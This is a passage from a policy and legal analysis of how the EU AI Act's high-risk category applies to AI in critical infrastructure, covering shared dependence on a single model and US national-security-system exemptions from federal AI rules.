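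Both suggestions work better for specialised control software than for a general-purpose assistant. A company that sells only to grid operators can spread the cost of compliance across its customers, most of whom need it. A chatbot company may have a few utilities among many thousands of business customers, and a utility may have bought the product to draft emails.

The software industry's response, BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), asks the Commission to require registration only when a provider knowingly sells to a critical entity that has disclosed its status. This would protect vendors from duties they couldn't have known about. It would also give vendors a reason not to ask about a customer's status, and customers who want a cheaper contract a reason not to disclose it.

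The Commission's wording varies: paragraph 190 refers to systems *used by* a critical entity, while the paragraphs on individual sectors refer to systems *intended to be used by* one. Under the first wording, a product could become high-risk when a government designates an existing customer as a critical entity. Under the second, the classification depends on the provider's plans, and a provider that markets to "every network operator in Europe" presumably intends to have critical ones among its customers. The second wording fits better with the AI Act's general reliance on intended purpose.

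In paragraph 186, the Commission also says that classification should take into account whether a customer's backup systems could prevent the harm. Identical software at two designated utilities could therefore be classified differently if only one utility has kept an independent manual procedure. BSA points out that a provider may not be able to see a customer's backup plans, particularly when it sells a ready-made tool.

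McCann FitzGerald explains that existing infrastructure systems, like existing medical devices, are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, so the exemption could last far longer for conventional software than for an assistant built on a rented model.

### The direct-protection test

A critical entity's AI system must also be a safety component. Under the product rules, a test of purpose and a test of failure determine this. For infrastructure, the European Commission focuses on whether the AI "directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure" against risks that would physically harm people or damage property.

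Paragraph 184 lists six qualifying functions for an AI system: detecting dangerous situations, detecting when maintenance is needed to avert a direct danger, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing its consequences, and supervising another safety system. Paragraph 181 excludes systems that only support staff, provide information, organise work or improve performance.

The Commission gives many examples, some of which are surprising:

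| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It prevents damage to the building and harm to people |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Live translation between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Staff and drivers need to understand each other for safe operation |
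| Adjustment of traffic lights to current traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for instance over 15 minutes | No | The link to potential harm is not direct |
| Warning to a grid control room about an expected outage | No | It is a precaution, and staff decide what to do |
| Check of photographs of newly installed electricity meters | No | It has no direct safety function |

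The grid forecast shows how narrow the test is. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and electricity traders, affect grid stability and interrupt the supply. It still excludes the forecast, because people would be hurt only if the operator acted on the bad forecast, reserves proved insufficient, and those who lost power were in a situation where that was dangerous.

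That is a sensible account of causation, but it fits poorly with recital 55, which reflects legislators' concern about large-scale harm. The Commission's test gives more weight to how directly a failure causes harm than to how far the harm could spread. A faulty forecast, for example, is less likely to hurt anyone than a faulty fire alarm, but it could affect a whole region rather than one building.

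Recital 55 also describes safety components as systems that protect either the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of persons and property. The Commission's main test relies almost entirely on the first of these. Its translation example fits the second much better, since a translation tool protects passengers and drivers but does nothing obvious to protect the physical integrity of a road.

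### Similar systems with different results

The storm assistant could be classified as high-risk or excluded. The European Commission counts an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. Deciding which lines to switch off is surely a decision about shutdown. But the Commission excludes a system that warns the control room of an approaching outage so that staff can switch loads, because it "only enriches the decision-making options", which the storm assistant also does.

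The difference may be whether the control room has other safeguards. The Commission describes the excluded warning system as one of several measures, and not essential for safe operation. If that is the difference, a utility could make the assistant high-risk, without any change by the vendor, by gradually removing the other measures, perhaps because the assistant had worked so well that nobody used them.

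A few other examples are hard to reconcile:

- The Commission excludes a traffic analytics platform partly because traffic systems can function without it. It includes an AI system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges, although it says that nobody needs the system to manage the bridges. The bridge example is closer to recital 55, which describes safety components as things that infrastructure does not need in order to function.
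- Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect the perimeter of an electricity site are high-risk. Robots that patrol a heating plant are not, because they can only detect problems and can't intervene. Yet detection is the first of the six qualifying functions.
- Detecting the need for maintenance can be a safety function, but the Commission excludes its two examples of predictive maintenance, one for roads and one for gas pipelines, because other safeguards remain in place.

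BSA similarly objects to the water example, arguing that software which analyses pressure data without controlling the water or replacing a required safety control should be treated like the excluded electricity tools. It also notes that water is the only sector for which the Commission gives only high-risk examples. BSA has a commercial interest in a narrow category, but its complaint about consistency seems correct, because an AI system that reads pressure data may do a very similar job to one that reads grid data.

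The translation tool is the most important example for general-purpose models because nearly all of them can translate. If a vendor advertises an assistant for translating between a control centre and its drivers, that use is high-risk if the transport operator is a critical entity. Using the same assistant to translate the staff newsletter falls outside the category. The vendor could clearly exclude control-room use, but if staff then used the assistant there as a matter of policy, the operator might itself become the provider.

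The omnibus makes the word "directly" harder to defend. The European Union's exception for dangerous failures, Article 6(1b), covers any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", whether or not it is part of a regulated product, and doesn't require a direct link. An authority could therefore argue that a forecasting tool qualifies if its failure would black out a hospital. The vendor would reply that "would" means more than "could", and that legislators amended the definition because they thought the old one went too far. The vendor probably has the better argument if the control room has real alternatives to the tool, but otherwise the authority probably does.

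A recommendation may be informational on its own, but an operator can connect the assistant to an AI agent that carries out the switching. According to Modulos, paragraph 75 of the draft treats such a combination as one system if its linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. This prevents a company from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. A utility may also create a high-risk system by connecting two products whose vendors don't know about each other.

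### Cybersecurity tools

Recital 55 excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components covered by point 2. The European Commission's examples of such tools include honeypots, which are decoys that attract attackers, and software that monitors a grid's communication networks for intruders.

In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and left roughly 225,000 customers without power, so the reason can't be that cyberattacks do no physical harm. A better justification is that the EU has a separate cybersecurity law for operators, and that a security tool protects the grid only indirectly, by keeping attackers away from it.

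The exclusion depends on the word "solely". A conventional intrusion detector qualifies because it serves only cybersecurity. A general-purpose model could monitor network traffic and transformer temperatures together, and might do so more effectively because an attack can show up in both. But if it also watches the transformers for signs of danger, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity. A utility could keep the exclusion for its cybersecurity tool by monitoring the transformers with a separate one, even if a combined tool were safer.

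The product rules have no equivalent exclusion, so a cybersecurity component can count as a safety component under them if its failure would endanger someone. For example, a program that blocks unauthorised commands to an infusion pump might qualify, because an attacker who got past it could change a patient's dose. Paragraph 38 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers such systems. BSA wants the Commission to add examples there and to confirm that standard products, such as identity management and threat detection, are not high-risk. It warns that classifying them as high-risk would discourage good security.

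BSA's concern is fair for a firewall on a device maker's office network, but weaker for a component meant to stop strangers from operating a pump. The difference between the two routes is still odd, because the same intrusion detector could be a safety component in a regulated product but not in the power station that supplies the product's electricity.

### Can a model or a data centre be critical infrastructure?

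AI can be part of another operator's critical infrastructure, but a large model developer might qualify as critical itself, because other services may depend on it.

The European Commission's list of digital infrastructure includes cloud computing, data centre services, content delivery networks and public communications networks. A government can therefore designate a company that runs data centres. The list has no entry for developing or supplying AI models. A developer could qualify only through another activity, most plausibly offering a cloud service.

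The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important services, uses the same definitions of cloud and data centre services. It defines a cloud service as one that gives customers on-demand remote access to a scalable and elastic pool of shared computing resources. Its recitals mention software as a service, which could describe a chatbot or a model that customers reach over the internet. The directive applies automatically to most medium-sized and large companies in the sectors it lists, so no government has to identify them first. These companies must manage their cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers.

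| Company | Critical entity under CER? | Covered by NIS2? |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord of data centres for other companies | Yes, if a government designates it | Yes, above the size threshold |
| Cloud company that hosts models for customers | Yes, if a government designates it | Yes, above the size threshold |
| Developer that sells online access to its own model | Arguably, as a cloud provider | Arguably, as a cloud provider |
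| Developer with a private data centre, used only for training | Not as a data centre provider | Not as a data centre provider |
| Developer that only publishes its model's weights | No | No, unless another activity brings it in |

The fourth row follows from a NIS2 recital that excludes data centres a company runs purely for its own purposes. The last row may matter most for infrastructure. If a water company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on site, the developer provides no continuing service, so neither directive has anything to regulate on the developer's side.

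Designating a data centre would have limited effect. The CER Directive exempts companies in digital infrastructure from most of its resilience duties because NIS2 already covers them. Designation would make point 2 of the AI Act apply, but only to safety components of the data centre itself. The AI that controls the fire alarm would therefore be high-risk, but the model running on the servers would not be, even if hospitals, railways and water companies across Europe used it.

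### The US definition

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)). The definition does not list services or require an operator to be formally designated. A widely used AI model could arguably qualify as a virtual asset if enough important services would stop without it.

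But section 5195c(e) imposes no duties by itself. It defines a term for other laws and policies, which determine what an operator has to do. A broad definition causes few problems when it mainly determines who is invited to meetings and who receives warnings about threats, but it matters more once a legislature attaches penalties to it.

The US federal government organises critical infrastructure protection by sector. A 2013 presidential directive set out 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and information technology, and gave each a lead agency. President Biden kept the 16 in a 2024 national security memorandum. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of that memorandum and other infrastructure policies. None of the 16 sectors is for AI. Model developers fit most naturally under information technology, whose lead agency is the Department of Homeland Security. Their customers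 are spread across all the other sectors.

A 2013 executive order on cybersecurity came closer to designating individual companies. It told DHS to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects, but to exclude commercial information technology products and consumer information technology services. The exclusion kept ordinary software companies off a list meant for power stations and banks. If DHS applied it to a commercially sold general-purpose model, the model would stay off the list no matter how many power stations and banks relied on it.

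### AI rules that reuse the term

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets binding rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It requires extra care with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including use in the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as dams, electrical grids and traffic control.

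An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and arrange human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use or waive a requirement, so a listed use does not always have to meet all of them.

M-25-21 governs federal agencies and affects vendors mainly through their contracts. It applies if the federal Bureau of Reclamation uses a model to help control a dam's gates, but not if a private company uses the same model at a similar dam. This resembles the example of the EU's two utilities, except that the dividing line is federal use rather than importance. The private company must still follow dam safety rules, just as large electricity companies must meet reliability and cybersecurity standards, but those rules were mostly written without AI in mind.

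DHS published its voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. The framework divides the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in design or implementation. It recommends different precautions for cloud companies, model developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

This division improves on both directives and OMB's memorandum because it gives the model developer a role without requiring anyone to decide first whether the model is infrastructure. A developer can evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities and an operator can keep a person in charge of the pumps, but neither can easily do the other's job.

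DHS wrote the framework with an advisory board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. It had set up the board under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used the definition in section 5195c(e). President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and DHS ended the memberships of its advisory committees at about the same time. Companies can still use the framework's recommendations. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a different measure, a centre through which infrastructure companies would share information about AI security threats.

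Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is mainly intended to limit regulation, and it restricts the state government's power to interfere with people's use of computing resources. It also requires private deployers to develop a risk management policy when a critical AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The policy must be reasonable and take account of recognised guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the requirement.

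The control test suits general-purpose models fairly well because it depends on what the model does at the facility, not on how its vendor advertised it. The test clearly covers an assistant that opens a valve, but an assistant that tells an operator to open the valve is a harder case, especially if the operator nearly always agrees. The duty is modest because the deployer has to write a policy and may do so after deploying the system.

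### Many operators, one model

Suppose twenty utilities each use an AI tool that fails dangerously in one year out of a hundred. If the tools fail independently, at least one will fail in about 18% of years, but ten are extremely unlikely to fail together. If all twenty tools run on the same model and fail only when the model does, all twenty will fail at once in one year out of a hundred, and none will fail in the other 99.

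Each utility faces the same 1% risk in both cases, and the average number of failures per year is also the same. An assessment of one utility at a time would therefore miss that the second case is much worse for the public. Grid operators plan to survive the loss of any single large component, and they can often get help from their neighbours, but the neighbours can do little if they have the same problem at the same time.

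A model can fail everywhere at once in several ways. The developer's service may go down, or an update may change the answers. An attacker may find a prompt that works against every product built on the model. The model may also have a flaw that goes unnoticed until an unusual event, such as an exceptional heatwave, when it gives every control room the same bad advice. Utilities that run their own copies avoid the outages and can postpone the updates, but their copies have the same flaws.

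The rules for individual operators can miss dependence on a shared model in two places. The CER Directive's test is whether an incident at a particular company would have significant disruptive effects. Two hundred waterworks may each be too small to qualify, although together they supply millions of people and rely on one model. The second gap is in the European Commission's guidance on backups. In its gas pipeline example, the Commission notes that the existing safety systems work independently, but paragraph 186 refers only to a redundant or backup system, without mentioning independence. A second assistant from a different vendor may look like a backup even though it runs on the same model.

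Such failures have happened with other software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but organisations that run essential services were heavily represented among CrowdStrike's customers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The product was a cybersecurity tool, which is a type that point 2 excludes.

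Using different models may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The study didn't test decisions about a power grid, so the percentage is a poor guide to infrastructure, but the findings weaken the assumption that a second model is an independent check.

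It is much less clear how much infrastructure already depends on one model. A utility may not know which model its vendor uses, and the vendor may switch between several. The AI Act will not make this public, because providers must register point 2 systems nationally rather than in the EU's public database. There is no good count of the utilities involved, so the argument about shared dependence rests on how models are sold and on failures of other widely used software.

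Some EU rules do address risks beyond the individual operator. NIS2 allows member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to jointly assess the risks of critical supply chains. In finance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical because many banks and insurers rely on them. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No equivalent designation exists for suppliers to water and electricity companies.

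The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models comes closer in one respect. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which it defines partly by a model's reach. But the definition covers only risks specific to a model's advanced capabilities. A flaw that an attacker exploits across many control rooms might qualify, but an ordinary service outage probably wouldn't, even though it might be just as serious for a utility that can no longer work without the model.

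### The case for a narrow category

The European Union explained in the omnibus that the old definition of a safety component could extend the high-risk category further than the risks justified. This is a reasonable concern for infrastructure. A grid operator uses a lot of forecasting and scheduling software, and most of the software's errors cost money rather than injure people. If every forecast needed a conformity assessment, a small operator might keep using a less accurate but exempt spreadsheet.

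Point 2 is also just one of several protections. Critical entities have duties under the CER Directive or NIS2 whether or not their AI is high-risk, and sector regulators can set further requirements. The AI Act adds most where a vendor's choices about data, testing or design could cause harm that the operator could not detect. That is more likely with an automated shutdown system than with a tool that drafts maintenance tickets.

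Excluding the maintenance tickets is easy to justify, but treating the same shutdown system differently at two companies because only one is on a government's list is harder to defend, especially when the vendor might not know which one is listed. A test based on the AI's function could avoid this problem and keep the category almost as narrow. It would cover more small operators, but only where the AI had a real safety role.

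Widening the category would not solve the problem of shared dependence. All twenty utilities could buy high-risk systems with complete documentation, well-tested outputs and trained supervisors, and every system could pass its assessment even though all of them ran on the same model. The assessments would reduce the chance that the model had a serious flaw, but neither the utilities nor their regulators would learn from them that all twenty depended on it.

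## National security systems and national security exemptions

When a European government identifies an electricity company as a critical entity, some of the company's AI becomes subject to stricter rules. In the United States, labeling a computer system a "national security system" has the opposite effect, exempting the AI inside it from the ordinary federal rules on AI. The EU's AI Act also has a national security exemption, but it depends on the AI system's purpose, whereas the US exemption depends on which computer system the AI belongs to. Because a general-purpose model can belong to many computer systems at once, the same weights can be exempt in one office and covered in another.

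### The US definition

Section 3552(b)(6) of title 44, among the US Code's *Definitions* (2018) for federal information security, covers information systems that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organisation uses or operates on its behalf. Such a system is a national security system if its function, operation or use:

- involves intelligence activities
- involves cryptologic activities, such as making and breaking codes, related to national security
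- involves command and control of military forces
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress made an exception for routine administrative and business applications, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. But the exception applies only to systems that would otherwise qualify as critical to a mission. Under the exception, an army's payroll system isn't a national security system merely because the army can't fight for long without paying its soldiers. It is still a national security system if it runs on a network that the army always protects as classified.

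Some of these grounds are much easier to meet than others. To qualify, translation software at a supply depot has to be critical to the direct fulfilment of a mission, while the same software in an intelligence office only has to involve intelligence activities. The statute sets no minimum for how much of a system's work must involve those activities.

### From buying computers to governing AI

In 1981, Congress exempted the Department of Defense from the general federal law on buying computers when the equipment was for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or critical missions. The amendment history in the US Code (2011) shows that Congress turned this exemption into a definition of national security systems in 1996, as part of new rules on managing information technology. The government-wide version, section 11103 of the US Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and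 Works*, doesn't mention classified systems. It exempts national security systems only partly, because agencies must still follow some of the rules, such as those on planning investments, as far as practicable.

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) added classified systems to the definition of a national security system. According to *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003), FISMA combined the definition used for purchasing with the Computer Security Act of 1987's treatment of classified systems.

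An older *Definitions* section in title 44 of the US Code worded the administrative exception more broadly. It provided that "this definition does not apply" to systems used for routine administration, which suggests that payroll software was excluded regardless of its other characteristics. Congress repealed that section in 2014 and kept the narrower exception.

The definition suited its two original purposes, procurement and information security. The military had good reasons to buy its command computers without going through a civilian purchasing office, and systems that hold secrets need strong protection. Applying the label also gives an agency more information security work. In AI policy, however, the label exempts the agency from work such as checking whether a model treats groups of people differently, even though a system's need for protection from spies has little to do with whether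 its answers could harm someone.

### How agencies apply it

Barker's guideline, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-59, turns the statutory definition of a national security system into a checklist of six questions. The head of each agency appoints an information security official, who answers the questions for each system, and a single "yes" makes it a national security system. Agencies may add questions, but they must base the decision exclusively on the statutory definition. Both civilian and military agencies use the checklist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, refers its staff to it in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

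Barker limits the statute's term "weapons" to those that US military forces own or control, plus any weapons of mass destruction. He defines "intelligence activities" as everything that intelligence agencies may do under Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order on US intelligence. Because that order also authorises some administrative and technical support, an intelligence agency could argue that its own office work counts as an intelligence activity. The argument is weak, because the administrative exception would then cover almost nothing in such an agency.

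The last item on the checklist is whether a system stores, processes or communicates classified information. This test is looser than the statute's, which requires that the system be protected "at all times" by procedures for classified information. Taken alone, the checklist item would cover an ordinary office system into which someone had once pasted a classified document.

A system's status can also change while it is in use. If the manager of a military or intelligence mission decides that an existing system has become critical to the mission, the manager must report this, and the system becomes a national security system until the mission ends. Barker warns agencies not to switch a system back and forth casually, because its security requirements change each time.

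A national security exemption that depends on how a system is used is a particular problem for a general-purpose assistant. A military headquarters might buy one to draft emails, come to depend on it for planning an operation, and then go back to using it for emails. The ordinary AI rules would apply before and after the operation but not during it, when mistakes would probably matter most.

If the agency that owns a system disagrees with a mission manager, either can take the dispute to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems. The guideline provides no such route for the people the system makes decisions about.

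### AI as a "component"

OMB borrowed the definition for its AI rules. Its March 2024 memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), excluded any AI serving as a "component of a National Security System". OMB kept the exemption in M-25-21, which replaced that memorandum in April 2025.

The word "component" suits a part with a fixed place in a system, such as the signal processor in a radar, but a general-purpose model has no fixed place. If a benefits office uses a model to sort disability claims, the office must follow M-25-21. If an intelligence cell uses the same weights to summarise intercepted messages, the model is a component of a national security system and M-25-21 doesn't apply. That much is reasonable, since the two offices do different work. Because the exemption depends on how a model is used,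 no vendor can sell a model that is exempt in itself.

The exemption also covers work unrelated to national security. M-24-10 applied only to a system's AI functions, but the exemption depends on the status of the whole system. Suppose an intelligence office's analysis system includes an AI tool for approving leave requests. The tool is exempt because it is a component of a national security system, although approving leave has nothing to do with intelligence.

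The public also learns less about exempt uses. The benefits office has to report its use of the model in an annual inventory and, if the use is high-impact and fully deployed, answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* excludes AI that is a component of a national security system or that intelligence agencies use, and it exempts the Department of Defense from the inventory entirely. OMB tells agencies to include a use if in doubt, and forbids them to withhold one from the public merely to avoid embarrassment. Neither rule has any effect once an agency has decided that its system is a national security system, because the system is then outside the inventory.

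| Use of the same model | National security system? | Does M-25-21 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office sorts disability claims | No | Yes |
| Intelligence cell summarises intercepted messages | Yes, because it involves intelligence activities | No |
| Army pay office answers soldiers' questions on an unclassified network | No, because of the administrative exception | Yes, but the army doesn't have to list it |
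| Same pay office on a network always protected as classified | Yes, because of the network | No |
| One platform serves both benefits staff and intelligence analysts | Depends on where the agency draws the system's boundary | Disputed for the benefits staff |

### One platform, two kinds of user

A department might run one assistant for both its benefits staff and a small intelligence office. It could treat the assistant as two systems, with separate accounts and data, and apply M-25-21 to the benefits system. Or it could treat the assistant as one system. Because that system's use would involve intelligence activities, the model that sorts disability claims would be a component of a national security system.

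M-25-21 is probably better read as still applying to the disability claims. OMB exempted AI "when it is being used" as a component of a national security system, which suggests judging each use separately, and staff handling a disability claim are not using the model for intelligence. A department that wanted the exemption could reply that the statute defines whole systems and that the model remains a component regardless of how someone uses it.

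Presidents of both parties have encouraged shared platforms. In his October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden predicted that a shared, multi-purpose AI capability might replace many of the government's individual tools. He asked defence and intelligence officials to find ways for several agencies to buy and use general-purpose systems together. In June 2026, President Trump ordered joint exchanges of data and models for tasks common to national security agencies. Sharing saves money, but it also gives agencies more chances to choose which AI rules they follow by deciding where one system ends and the next begins.

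### The objection in 2024 and OMB's answer

Members of the public raised this problem in comments on the draft of M-24-10. OMB received 208 written submissions and summarised them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters considered the definition of a national security system too broad. They feared that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and so shield AI used in law enforcement or immigration from the rules. Some asked OMB to state that its rules covered "dual-use systems", meaning systems that serve both national security and other purposes or that civilian and intelligence agencies share. Others wanted no exemptions for the military or the intelligence agencies.

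OMB rejected these requests for several reasons. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had directed OMB to leave national security systems to a separate memorandum, and Congress had already excluded the intelligence agencies from the Advancing American AI Act, one of the laws M-24-10 was based on. OMB added that agencies do not apply the national security system label lightly, because the law limits the grounds for using it and the label brings strict security requirements under the presidential directives National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8.

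OMB could hardly have ignored a presidential order, so its legal answer was sound at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but OMB kept the exemption.

The argument about security requirements is weaker. An agency would be unlikely to put a simple office tool through expensive security controls just to avoid an AI impact assessment. But an agency that already runs a classified network has paid for most of those controls, and can add a general-purpose assistant to that network for comparatively little. OMB also didn't answer the commenters' most practical question, which was how to treat a platform that does both kinds of work.

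### The rules that filled the exempt space

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued with Biden's memorandum, placed every federal use of AI under either M-24-10 or the framework itself, so that exempt AI would still have rules. An agency could still choose which of the two applied by how it drew a system's boundary.

The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, or to remove humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without sufficiently warning the reader, a rule that applied directly to analysts who used chatbots.

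For high-impact uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to take precautions similar to those in M-24-10. They had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the AI in realistic conditions, look for harmful bias, train operators and monitor results. The framework also adopted M-24-10's list of sensitive uses where these happened inside the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. This answered part of the commenters' objection, because an immigration tool that an agency had moved into a national security system would still have faced similar requirements.

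When an agency bought a model and could not see its training data, the White House also required the agency to get enough information from the supplier to judge whether the data suited the task, and to record in general terms where the data came from. This was more realistic than the AI Act's data duties, which can fall on a company that has never seen a model's training data.

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following these practices. Their chief AI officers could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Departments had to publish the number of waivers, but not the details.

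### What the June 2026 memorandum replaced

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The section doesn't name the framework, but the phrase probably refers mainly to it, because the framework was written to carry out section 4.2 of Biden's memorandum.

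The status of the policies that individual departments wrote under the framework is less clear. They could count as associated guidance too, but section 3(e) requires agencies to *update* their policies after new guidance arrives, which suggests that some of the old ones stay in force until then.

| Subject | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
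| High-impact uses | A list, with minimum precautions | No list |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use, with independent evaluation where practicable | Rigorous testing in general, with standard methods to follow |
| Records | Annual inventory for the president's national security adviser, and a public count of waivers | Reporting rules left to a later policy |
| AI that affects federal staff | Notice of adverse decisions, and a human appeal where practicable | No specific protection |
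| Responsibility | Chief AI officers, governance boards, and privacy and civil liberties officials | Commanders, directors and heads of agencies |

Some safeguards remain. AI must be reliable and controllable, its use must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and specified types of officials are accountable for this "at every level of command". Trump also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The framework went further by prohibiting some uses that might otherwise have been legal, such as inferring people's emotions from their personal data without a lawful and justified reason.

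M-25-21 doesn't apply to a personnel tool that an employee uses to ask for leave on a classified network. Under the framework, an employee demoted with the help of such a tool would have received notice, and a person would have reconsidered the decision where practicable. Employees on these networks have lost both protections because the new memorandum has no equivalent.

The memorandum's longer-term effect depends mostly on a policy for AI in national security systems, which Trump told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The policy must be as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate. If the two bodies follow that instruction closely, exempt AI could face much the same tests as other federal AI. But the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the policy, whereas Biden ordered the framework to be made public. A separate annex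 is classified.

Commentators disagreed about the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of voicing support for constitutional rights without acting on it. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum is not deregulation and that its purpose is to manage the government's dependence on AI it does not own.

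Both have a point, because they are discussing different risks. Trump tightened control over suppliers with rules that bar any company from being able to switch off or secretly alter AI that a mission depends on, and that let agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. These rules protect the government from its vendors, while the rules he removed mostly protected other people from the government's mistakes.

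### Which systems now count

A week later, the president replaced the security rules for these systems in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. It rescinds both directives that OMB had cited in 2024 as a reason to trust the label, but the new rules are also strict. National security systems must generally meet or exceed NIST's security standards, and every agency must keep an annual inventory of its own national security systems. The inventory covers systems rather than uses of AI, and agencies share it with the NSA, not the public.

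Trump also ordered a working group to "deconflict" how civilian agencies identify national security systems, which suggests they haven't done so consistently. That gives some support to the commenters who worried about those agencies in 2024.

The definition of a national security system has become less certain. For its own purposes, the White House adds two provisions of FISMA to the statutory definition. They cover military and intelligence systems that hold information whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the agency's mission. A large military logistics system might qualify under these provisions even if the administrative exception would otherwise exclude it. M-24-10 used only the narrower statutory definition, and the June memorandum on AI refers to national security systems without defining them. If the new AI policy uses the broader definition while M-25-21 keeps the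 narrower one, the logistics system could fall under both policies.

The memorandum on AI also applies much of its policy to the "national security enterprise", which includes any agency that uses a national security system. Under a literal reading, an agriculture department with one classified network would belong to it, and the policy would cover the AI its staff use to answer farmers' questions, which M-25-21 would also cover.

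Public descriptions are looser still. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the security memorandum describes national security systems as those that process classified information or "support military and intelligence missions". Almost any government computer supports a mission in some way. The fact sheet has no legal force, but an official who relied on its description would exempt far more AI than the statute allows.

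### "Exclusively" in the AI Act

The AI Act has no category of national security system. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether a public body or a private contractor carries out the activity.

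"Exclusively" would exclude very few general-purpose systems if it referred to everything a product could do. Recital 24 explains how the exemption applies when a system has more than one purpose:

- If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company must comply with it. Armed forces can still use the system for military purposes without following the Act.
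- If a company sells a system for civilian purposes and an army then uses it for defence, the Act doesn't apply to the army's use.
- If a system built for an army is later used for something else, even temporarily, the Act applies. The new user must make sure that the system complies, unless it already does.

A chatbot sold to everyone stays under the Act even if an intelligence service is among the customers, but the service's own use is exempt. This handles a shared product better than the US component test does, because the exemption depends on the purpose of each use and doesn't spread to everything else on the same platform. Payroll software on a classified network would probably still fall under the Act, since paying staff is not obviously a national security purpose. A defence ministry might disagree, and the Act has no list of administrative tasks that would settle the question.

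Recital 24 treats law enforcement as a purpose outside the exemption. That distinction is hard to apply in a service that investigates both terrorism and ordinary crime. An officer could use the same assistant to search for a terrorist cell and then for a burglar, and the Act would apply only to the second search. A regulator checking that search would need the assistant's logs, which the service might refuse to hand over because they also record the secret terrorism search.

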